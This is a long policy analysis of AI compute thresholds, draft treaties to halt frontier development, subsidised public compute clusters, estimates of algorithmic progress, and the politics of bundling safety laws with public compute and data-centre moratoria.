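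Open models below the danger level are the benefit most likely to satisfy both sides. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund them as global public goods, and offers Apertus as a proof of concept. But training Apertus 70B took more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using it while forbidding new models of the same size, and Miotti's treaty would make it illegal to own a copy. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would therefore rule out the most dependable benefit on offer, unless the technical body grants an exception.

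Monitoring could help solve O'Keefe's problem. If inspectors already watched every cluster above 16 chips, a supplier could donate 1,000 H100s to a regional centre in Nairobi with less fear that someone would use them for a forbidden run. Negotiators could also require rich members to deliver the first chips, or pay several years of funding into a common account, before the limits took effect, and could let a recipient's duties lapse if deliveries stopped. None of the four plans contains such a clause. It would not force a great power to keep paying, but it would free poorer members from a bargain the other side had abandoned.

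### Who stays ahead

Critics can object that an exempt laboratory creates permanent haves and have-nots. Miotti answers that no country or company would hold the exemption, because MAGIC would belong to all its members and distribute what it made. That is fairer than exempting named states, but a secure laboratory has to be somewhere, and the countries that supplied its chips and most of its scientists would probably know more about its work than the others. Its powers would matter most after the scientists decided they could build superintelligence safely, and Miotti says little about who would then control it.

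Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by exempting no laboratory, although their exceptions could benefit particular projects. They would allow lighter inspections at sites that are sensitive for national security, which would mostly help countries with large militaries and intelligence services. They acknowledge that other members might see this as unfair.

A second worry is that a cap could lock in the current ranking of countries in AI. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since the naval powers agreed to limits that forced them to scrap dozens of warships. But the treaty also allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

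Supporters of a cap can reply that it also stops the leaders from pulling further ahead. Without one, a country that does nothing falls further behind every year as frontier training runs grow. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, training a new model at the legal limit would cost around $5 million, which dozens of countries could afford. That is about a quarter of the average support India has committed to each of its 12 chosen start-ups.

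This reply works for new models, but less well for existing ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them and train them a little further, while a newcomer would have to stop at 10^24. The newcomer could use the many models that are open, but the best closed ones would stay with their owners for as long as the halt lasted. Limits on chip research and on sales of chipmaking equipment would similarly protect the countries that already have the factories. Miotti's ban on possession would remove the leaders' head start altogether, which makes them very unlikely to sign it.

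Scher and colleagues also respond to the objection that their agreement would concentrate power and help authoritarian governments. They concede that rulers could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but they expect that without an agreement a private company will build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument will be much less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because the surveillance would start immediately.

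Collecting chips in declared sites also carries a risk for small countries. Scher and colleagues favour consolidation partly because it makes a country's chips easier to disable. Stauffacher reports that data centres in the Gulf were attacked during hostilities in June 2026, and that the outages spread through banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries outside the fighting. A government that had moved its public computing into two or three known buildings would have reason to worry about such attacks, even if it kept to the agreement.

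### Low thresholds and academic work

The low thresholds would affect a lot of public research. The European models BLOOM and EuroLLM-9B both fall between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Under the MIRI agreement, each would have needed approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, as would most of the open-weight models in Epoch AI's older data. The research restrictions would go further, because a professor who found a much cheaper way to train language models might not be allowed to publish or teach it.

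Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. They think setting the limit too high could be fatal, while setting it too low would only delay some useful models. They would rather regulate models by their capabilities, but no one can reliably predict those before training. O'Keefe and Stauffacher do rely on capabilities, and O'Keefe would test a model after training but before deployment. Scher and colleagues think that may be too late, because someone could steal the model or it could help build its successor.

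The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous training is, but it also affects fairness. People who think a badly behaved model can always be kept in the laboratory can accept a threshold as high as Stauffacher's, which would leave universities and nearly all poorer countries unrestricted. Those who think training itself is dangerous will want a lower threshold, and they will have reason to lower it further each year as algorithms improve.

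Even the low threshold depends on existing models being unable to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves, which may not remain true. The agreement would let these models keep running because they did not seem capable enough in August 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring what models do is harder than monitoring training, and that it will get harder the longer governments wait. If existing models could do the forbidden research, the agreement would also have to control their use, and other countries would lose part of the main benefit it offers them.

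### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the idea of slowing frontier development moved from treaty drafts into public argument among AI companies. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

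The steps that Amodei outlined are a long way from a treaty. They include no FLOP threshold, and an evaluator inside a company may find a danger but does not limit the size of a training run. The steps also leave open what countries without a frontier developer would gain.

According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. In August, when Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, he had urged the US government to lower barriers for open models, the Hindustan Times reported.

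The proposal could help smaller companies by giving them time to catch up while the leaders slowed down. But an agreement among the leaders about how fast to move could also end up restricting who may compete with them. The outcome would depend on whether the limits applied only to the largest training runs and whether anyone outside the leading companies helped to set them.

Governments outside the United States and China had similar concerns. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping and the Brazilian and Turkish calls for UN rules were more about who would decide than about the exact limit. Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Scher and colleagues' proposal requires the United States to be one of the two members of its council, and O'Keefe's requires it to lead the alliance that controls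 the chips.

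## Can access be subsidised below a threshold that keeps working?

Every hybrid package assumes that some amount of compute is large enough to be useful and small enough to be safe. The range of such amounts is wide today. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, so an amount that looks safe now may not look safe a few years after a public cluster opens. How long a package can last depends on how fast this requirement falls, which researchers struggle to measure, and on whether training compute remains a good indicator of what a model can do.

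### What a cluster can train

The formula for training compute, turned around, gives the time a cluster needs to reach a threshold:

time = threshold / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

The times below assume chips that peak at 10^15 FLOP per second, slightly faster than an H100, and reach 35 per cent of that in practice (their utilisation).

| Chips | To 10^24 FLOP | To 10^25 FLOP | To 10^26 FLOP |
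|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 days | 331 days | 9 years |
| 5,000 | 6.6 days | 66 days | 661 days |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days |

Five thousand H100s would cost about $170 million at their 2022 price, which a large state or a medium-sized country could afford. A training run on them would cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two months and the American threshold of 10^26 in almost two years. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, like the largest planned gigafactories, it would cross the first in three days and the second in a month. Under the lowest cap in the treaty drafts, 10^24 FLOP, the run would have to stop after a week on the smaller cluster and after a working day on the larger one.

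Those times assume that one project has the whole machine, but public clusters have many users. If 200 projects shared 5,000 chips equally, each would have 25 chips and could perform 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is more than EuroLLM-9B took to train, but each project would need 3.6 years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 36 years to reach 10^25. If they shared 100,000 chips, each could perform 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year, which is over the treaty cap but under both legal thresholds.

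So a threshold matters mainly to the few projects that get a large part of a public cluster, and rarely to its ordinary users. A single run of 10^25 FLOP would use 18 per cent of the smaller cluster's annual compute, and nobody could start one without the operator's agreement. The operator could keep every project below a chosen amount by limiting allocations, without any new law. A limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, would still allow a project 20 days on all 5,000 chips.

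Users could get around such limits by pooling several teams' shares or by adapting an open-weight model. In the second case, only the small amount of compute used for the adaptation would count against the team's allocation, not the compute used to train the original model.

### How fast the range moves

Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. What takes 10^26 FLOP today then takes 10^25 after

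years = ln(10) / ln(g)

The usual value of g, about 3, comes from a 2024 study of language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this value, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. More recent estimates are mostly higher and much less certain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. It estimates how much ability extra compute adds by comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, since those models share a training recipe. It attributes the rest of the progress to better methods, which gives a g of 6. But this estimate depends heavily on the generation used, with Llama 2 alone giving 4 and Llama 3.1 giving 20.

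MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a more direct approach by tracking, for each level on a benchmark index, how quickly the smallest training run to reach that level shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median rate is 16× per year and a weighted average is about 60×, but the rates for single levels range from 2× to almost 30,000×. The post's final estimate is 20×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that reviews the published estimates, gives 10× as a best guess.

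Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates to get a lower figure of about 2.5. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running models, so the figure is only partly about training.

| Estimate | g | Range | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 2024 study of language models | 3 | 2 to 6 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
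| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months | 1.5 years |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from poor data. Companies hide how much compute they use, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's measures how quickly others can cheaply match an ability that somebody has already demonstrated. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's output, so they may move faster than the leader did. This catch-up rate is the relevant one if a threshold is meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading. MIRI's own draft treaty assumed threefold progress a year, and at twentyfold its cap would need lowering almost three times as often.

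A government can leave its threshold where it is or lower it as training comes to need less compute. Nobody knows at what level models become dangerous, but suppose it is 10^26 FLOP and the government leaves its threshold there. A 5,000-chip cluster needs almost two years to train such a model today. At a g of 3, it would need 66 days in 2.1 years and a week in 4.2 years. After a little over eight years, a single chip running for a year would be enough. At a g of 10, that would happen after four years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that rules based on compute probably become unworkable at about the point where one chip is enough.

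Lowering the threshold eventually restricts the people the subsidy was for. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and is divided by g each year would reach the ordinary project's yearly 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 5.4 years at a g of 3, 3.3 years at 6 and two years at 20. Small countries would be restricted sooner, because a national model uses more compute than an ordinary project. At a g of 3, a run the size of Apertus 70B would exceed the threshold in about two and a half years.

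### Do small users share in the progress?

In principle, a falling threshold should limit universities less than one would expect from these numbers. The better training methods that lead a regulator to lower the threshold also get more out of each operation, so a project could still train a model as good as the old threshold allowed, though not a better one. This works only if better methods help small training runs as much as large ones.

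Algorithmic progress may help small developers less than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the changes together saved less than a factor of 10 in compute. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of quality and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to larger runs, they concluded that most of the measured progress came from the transformer and one other change that helps more at scale. They infer that big developers have gained more from this progress than small ones. Tadepalli calculates that without the gains that depend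 on scale, efficiency improved by only about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a small laboratory would wait more than 25 years for a tenfold gain.

If this is right, it helps supporters of restriction, because abilities would reach small clusters more slowly than the frontier figures imply, and a cap on compute would itself slow progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that, on this account, the apparent gains would have been much smaller if developers had not kept using more compute. Universities would be worse off if a regulator lowered the threshold at the frontier's pace, because they would lose compute faster than better methods made up for it.

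The evidence is thin, though. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which may explain much of the progress and which small developers can use too. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much better on a broad test of knowledge. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (Dwyer, 2026), a review of research on training with limited compute, finds that too few researchers have tested these patterns on small hardware.

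Recent models suggest that a modest amount of compute can train a capable system. The discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than Apertus 70B. A critic of the post's method still predicted that within a year somebody would match the model's benchmark score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly what the ordinary project on the 5,000-chip cluster gets in a year. The critic also warned that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, so a matching score may overstate the newer model's ability.

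### What a training threshold misses

A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. If that ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the distilled model would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20 days on 5,000 chips. The ratio probably won't hold as well, since DistilBERT was much simpler than today's models.

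Distillation needs a finished large model to learn from, so how much it weakens a rule depends on whether the rule lets anyone train one. A cap that stopped everyone from training large models would leave nothing to distil, but a reporting duty would still allow them, and developers far below the threshold could then copy their abilities. New York's original RAISE Act covered some cheap models distilled from large ones. A similar rule for public clusters would burden many academic projects, because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to get a good small model.

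Developers also spend compute after the main training run, when they refine the model and when customers use it. Reasoning models work on a problem for longer before they answer, which improves the answers without a larger training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet does better on many benchmarks. By one rough rule in the literature, doubling the compute for running a model makes up for halving the compute for training it. By that rule, a user who spent ten times as much compute on each answer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations while using one trained with 10^25. An operator who limits a project's total hours would count this extra compute, but a legal threshold on training would not. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of compute for running models might only be possible on large clusters, which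 his proposed regime would already monitor.

The biggest weakness of a compute threshold is that a few chips are enough to run a dangerous model once its weights are public or stolen. Any useful amount of compute is then too much to be safe. The protection a threshold offers therefore also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. If open models keep following that closely, the two extra years a small cluster would need to train an equivalent from scratch add little protection.

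Releasing a model to help universities also gives it to everyone else, and no compute threshold can separate the two groups. For policies that try to both restrict and share compute, this is a harder conflict than the size of a subsidised cluster.

### If capability will spread anyway

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will catch up even without help. They start from a standard estimate of how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as training compute C rises:

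loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

By this formula, no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. The loss is about 1.90 at 10^24 FLOP, 1.84 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part above 1.7 by only 30 per cent.

They compare a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold each year with one that always spends $1,000. Better chips and methods nearly quadruple what the fixed budget can buy each year. The gap in loss between the two developers widens at first, peaks a little over three years after their budgets were equal, and then shrinks. They conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to keep frontier abilities from becoming available to everyone. If so, a government gains little by denying compute to universities.

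However, loss may be a poor guide to danger. They concede that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in skill, because very few of the words in a training text depend on, say, arithmetic. In a contest between two systems, the slightly better one may win nearly every time. Models can also learn skills that human text does not contain, by practising tasks and training on the results, and the formula may not apply to those skills. Their check against real models was inconclusive. Among the models whose size they knew, the gap between large and small seemed to be constant or growing.

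Someone who accepts the whole argument can still want a threshold, because a delay is valuable in itself. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson describe a "governance window" in which only a few organisations have the most powerful models and can learn how they fail and design safeguards before the models spread. Governments could also use the time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for engineered diseases. Barnett adds that some steps can't be reversed. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Even a short delay would leave more time to decide whether to train such a model.

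Supporters of compute equity will see a problem with the window. While it lasts, a small group has abilities that others lack, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson warn that the group can use them to gather power. A longer window increases both the safety benefit and this danger.

Subsidised compute shortens the delay for whoever receives it. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year for the same money, as they assume, a grant of ten times the compute a laboratory could afford brings each ability forward by ln(10) / ln(1.4 × g) years. That is 1.6 years at a g of 3 and about ten months at a g of 10. Most users of a public cluster get early access to abilities the leading companies have had for years, so the risk to safety is small. It would be larger for a national project that came close to the frontier.

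### Revising the threshold

A regulator could update the threshold regularly, but it would have to choose how fast. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats a compute threshold as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and discusses when and how to update it. If a regulator lowered the threshold threefold a year and the true g was 10, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years, which would hurt supporters of restriction. If the regulator guessed 10 and the truth was 3, the threshold would be 11 times too low after two years, and developers of harmless models would carry needless duties, which would hurt universities and small countries.

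Frequent revision also makes it hard to plan a public cluster, whose chips last about four years. A law could set a floor for the threshold for that long, much like the $100 million minimum in SB 1047, but regulators then couldn't go below it if something unexpected happened.

A surprise is possible because AI systems may soon do much of the research that raises g. Tadepalli models whether such research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. The acceleration continued in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli says this share is not a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. An annual review would be far too slow if that acceleration began.

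Regulators could instead count "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP of a run by the efficiency of the developer's methods, so that the threshold doesn't become outdated as methods improve. But Gundlach and colleagues find that measured progress can look exponential against one older method and zero against another, so the count would depend on which method regulators chose as the baseline. Developers would have an incentive to argue for a favourable baseline, and large companies can pay for better arguments than universities can.

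### Testing abilities or exempting small developers

The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. This would cover any dangerous model, including a distilled copy, however little compute its developer used. The drawback for supporters of restriction is that tests come after training, which Scher and colleagues think may be too late. Barnett also warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

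Without a compute threshold, a university or other small developer could not know before training whether the duties would apply, and every developer might have to pay for tests. Testing only models above a modest compute threshold would avoid most of these problems. A public cluster could also run the tests for its own users, which would give academics the independent evaluation work many of them want.

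Thresholds based on the size of the developer, like the $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53, burden start-ups least, and they keep exempting small companies however efficient training becomes. But a small company that distilled a frontier model on subsidised chips would also escape most of the duties, and the number of companies able to do this will grow with g. A revenue test can also cover large universities unless the law exempts them.

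### Conditions on use

A government could attach conditions to the compute it provides instead of capping the amount. Barnett recommends a version of this for the whole market. Governments would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to use chips remotely, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres that inspectors can find. He expects this to preserve broad access at a relatively small cost.

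People who want access would probably dispute that the burden is small, since many already object to relying on foreign clouds. Some research also involves medical records or other data that must stay on site.

Public clusters suit this approach best because they already choose their users. The operator can check identities, ask what a project is for, record how much compute it uses and withdraw the allocation if the project changes. The operator could also set extra conditions for large projects, such as tests before release, without burdening the 25-chip user. Supporters of restriction would have to accept that these conditions bind only the cluster's users, not people with private machines.

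Inspecting what runs on the chips would be harder than checking who uses them. Monitoring would ideally distinguish a training run from ordinary use without exposing the researcher's work, and Barnett says the existing methods must advance beyond prototypes before they could withstand a determined state. Access conditions no longer work once a model leaves the cluster, so the rule on publication matters most. NAIRR requires its users to publish their results, while a safety condition might require a few users to keep a model's weights private. The operator would have to decide which rule applies before awarding compute hours.

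## Does public compute win support for restrictions?

A supporter of compute restrictions might back a public cluster for its own sake or to win over people who would otherwise oppose the restrictions. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both combined safety rules with a plan for a public cluster, CalCompute, partly to win such people over. This can work only if they want the compute and believe they will get it.

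### What a side payment has to be worth

Legislators often get a bill passed by adding something for members who would otherwise vote against it, such as a bridge in a member's district. This kind of addition, called a side payment, leaves the rest of the bill unchanged, unlike Senator Scott Wiener's August 2024 amendments to SB 1047, which softened the bill's duties.

An outside group that is asked to support a bill faces a similar choice to the doubtful member's. In a simple model, it backs the bundle if

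value of access × chance that the access is funded > expected cost of the restriction

Suppose the group values the access at 5 and the harm from the restriction at 2. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. If the access has a 50 per cent chance of being funded, its expected value is 2.5 and the group joins. At 20 per cent, the expected value is 1 and the group refuses. The break-even point is 40 per cent.

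An exemption can win a group's support just as a better offer can. If a high threshold exempts most of the group's members and cuts its expected loss from 2 to 0.5, the group joins even at a 20 per cent chance. An exemption also takes effect with the law and needs no budget.

The model leaves out the chance that the group will get its compute anyway. If that chance is 20 per cent, a bundle that offers a 50 per cent chance raises it by only 30 percentage points. That gain is worth 1.5, so the group should refuse. New York's universities already had Empire AI when legislators passed the RAISE Act, so nobody could have offered it to them in return for supporting the act.

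Some groups support restrictions without needing public compute in return. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) praises the safety rules as well as the public compute cluster, and a group that likes the rules will back a bill combining the two even if the cluster's funding is doubtful. The open-source developers and academics who feared SB 1047 did need something in return for their support.

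Timing also weakens the offer. SB 53's safety rules needed no further vote, but its cluster had to wait for a budget. Once such a law passes, the people who wanted the restriction have less reason to fight for the cluster's funding. Legislators could prevent this by delaying the restriction until the cluster is funded, but that would let a budget committee postpone safety rules, which few safety advocates would accept.

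### The cases side by side

| Case | Restriction | Provision | Exemption | Joined or separate | Access funded? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety duties above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Plan for CalCompute | Smaller training runs | One bill | No | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks and incident reports above 10^26 | Plan for CalCompute | Most duties skip firms with revenue up to $500 million | One law | Apparently not | Safety rules are law, no cluster |
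| New York | RAISE Act, close to SB 53 | Empire AI | Similar to SB 53 | Separate | Yes | Cluster runs, act takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Reports above 10^26 | NAIRR pilot | Smaller training runs | One order | By agencies and donors | Reporting ended, NAIRR continues |
| European Union | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | AI factories, planned gigafactories | Smaller models, with further relief for open ones | Separate | Factories yes, gigafactories partly | Both continue |
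| US chip quotas | Limits on chip imports by country | None | 18 allies, and small orders outside embargoed countries | One rule | No money involved | Withdrawn before it applied |
| United Nations | None | Proposed fund of up to $3 billion | Not applicable | Access only | No | No announced pledges |
| India | No compute threshold | Subsidised GPUs | Not applicable | Access only | Yes | Running, with many idle chips |
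| Treaty drafts | Caps, approvals or tests | Promises of varying strength | Usually small training runs | One text | No | No government has adopted one |

No government that combined AI safety rules and public compute in one package has yet kept both working. California has the safety rules but not the computing cluster, while the federal government has shared compute but not the reporting duty. New York and the European Union adopted the two separately and have both, although New York's safety law has not taken effect.

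Several other explanations fit these cases equally well as the idea that bundling fails. Empire AI and CalCompute also differed in their political backing and donors. Trump would surely have revoked Biden's order even if it had never mentioned NAIRR. The European Union and India wanted compute for industrial reasons and would have paid for it without any safety law. Weak support for a cluster may also be the cause of bundling, if politicians attach the cluster to a safety bill because they cannot get money for it by itself. Nobody can separate these explanations with so few cases, especially since the American thresholds were copied from one another.

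The table shows what governments delivered, not whether promising public compute won support for restrictions. The best sign that it did is the University of California's support for SB 53, since the university would host CalCompute. But SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, which may have mattered more to the university than the cluster. The state's labour federation also supported SB 53, which promised labour seats on the planning body, but those seats were very easy to promise.

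### What safety advocates say about allies

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast *80,000 Hours*, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front". The front would promote one large bill that added measures on union concerns, actors, disinformation and AI ethics to the rules in SB 1047. The policy writer Dean Ball, who feared that the safety movement would become generally anti-AI, called this an "unholy alliance" but thought it might work.

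Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that safety advocates should compare the deals offered by Ball's side and by the socialists and take the better one. He doubted that Ball's was worth much, because the sponsors of SB 1047 had already weakened the bill and large technology companies had ignored the concessions. His theory was that some on the left had thought safety advocates were working for the technology companies, and warmed to them when the fight over the bill showed otherwise. The passages he quotes from two socialist magazines do not mention CalCompute. If he is right, opposing Google and Meta earned more goodwill than offering a public computing cluster did. The evidence is thin, though, because he admits that the author of one article belongs to his own movement.

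By 2026 the argument was about building a mass movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but calls these subjects "side roads" to the same destination. Neither McCoy's list nor Wiblin's includes access to compute, which suggests that safety advocates seldom think of offering it to potential allies.

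Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, makes the fullest case against building a popular movement for AI safety. He argues that useful safety policies change with the technology, while a popular movement holds on to its demands. A movement built around a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for instance, would now be campaigning for something unworkable. He also argues that more popular causes would take over the movement, and that politicians might start to dismiss existing public support for AI rules if they learned that safety funders had organised the movement.

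Leicht prefers narrow groups that each represent a real constituency. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material and also co-sponsored both Californian bills. A limited deal between a few sponsors over one bill is closer to his advice than Wiblin's popular front is, so his argument does not rule out bundles like SB 53.

He also fears that a broad coalition would drop extinction risk from any law it passed. A reply in Transformer argues that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, according to a Seismic survey, so the issue may need a coalition to be considered at all.

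### Too much compute, or too little

Unlike other concessions, a public cluster may speed up the technology that safety advocates want to slow down. The direct effect is usually tiny because most public clusters are much smaller than the companies' own. Indirect effects could be larger, since students who learn on public machines often go to work for the companies, and researchers publish methods that make training cheaper for everyone. A draft treaty by MIRI researchers to halt frontier development would ban some of that research. A government that has spent billions on gigafactories also gains a stake in the industry's growth.

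These worries are reasonable for a gigafactory or a national model, but weak for a cluster that gives each project 25 chips. Safety advocates could reduce the worries by offering machines reserved for testing models and defensive research. That would suit many academics but be less useful to an open-source developer who wants to train a model.

Access advocates have more reason to worry that the offer is a token. When Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) said that CalCompute "arrives not a moment too soon". A promise like this may win support once. Anyone who has seen the delay in funding the cluster since then could reasonably put the chance of funding well below 40 per cent the next time, and in the model they would then refuse the offer.

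### Access advocates who want fewer data centres

Not everyone who objects to a few companies controlling compute wants more compute. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, want governments to tax AI computation and build "Public AI" under democratic control. They do not propose spending the tax on the public systems, but a legislature could, and a dedicated tax would be a firmer commitment to public compute than funding that depends on annual budgets. They are unlikely allies for safety groups, though, because they regard the campaign spending on AI safety by groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI as mostly marketing and think the concentration of wealth and power is the greater danger.

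The AI Now Institute criticised the plans for NAIRR in 2021, and its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* goes further, asking Washington to stop construction until public protections are in place. People who want less building may see a new cluster as harmful, so adding one to a safety bill could drive them away even if it appeals to universities that are short of chips.

Campaigners against data centres have built a much larger coalition than either side of the compute debate. More than 230 progressive groups asked Congress for a national moratorium in December 2025, and within days Bernie Sanders became the first national politician to call for one, according to Mother Jones (2026). By June 2026 the number of groups had passed 520. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth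 among the signatories. Their letter is mostly about energy, water and pollution, but it also raises lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration.

The campaign has spread since then. TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* reports that more than 100 organisations in 15 European countries are asking for a pause on large new data centres. In the United States, 115 groups want a moratorium on federal land, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul, who also gave New York its state computing cluster and AI safety law, announced a one-year moratorium on data centres there.

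### A moratorium as a bundle

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their federal bill in March 2026, and she introduced the House version on 24 June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press expected neither chamber to advance the bill (carried by WRTV as *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

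The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, ensured that workers shared in the gains, and barred new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or receiving government subsidies. Under SB 53, the safety side received its half first, and the access advocates must wait for theirs. The moratorium would instead stay in place until every group's demands were met, so no group could take its share and leave the coalition. The drawback is that such a broad coalition has to win all its demands at once.

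The bill would restrict public compute as well as private, because it has no exemption for universities or public bodies. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts (enough for about 16,000 H100s) with dense or liquid-cooled equipment. Read literally, its ban on subsidies could stop a state from paying for its own cluster even after the moratorium ended.

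The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. India, which has no separate AI law, would lose its supply of American chips. The European Union probably would too, because it does not require official approval before a model is released. The ban would restrict access to technology much more widely than the chip quotas of 2025, though the bill's supporters include many critics of Big Tech's power. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that the ban would impose American labour and environmental priorities on other countries. She calls the whole bill a "progressive policy grab bag" and thinks that tying so many problems together makes each of them less likely to be solved. A reader replied under her article that coalitions form this way, and that the bill introduces people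 worried about jobs or electricity to the larger risks of AI.

Hodan Omaar's *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up* (2026) makes a harsher version of Purser's point, accusing the bill's sponsors of choosing the moratorium first and then looking for enough fears to support it. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but expresses concern that presenting it as a partisan cause will break up local coalitions that cross party lines.

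### Whether the two movements have joined

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, both leading safety advocates, met Sanders in February 2026, a month before he announced the bill. The bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. But safety groups and data-centre campaigners mostly organise separately. None of the signatories that Food & Water Watch names is an AI safety group, although the full list may include some.

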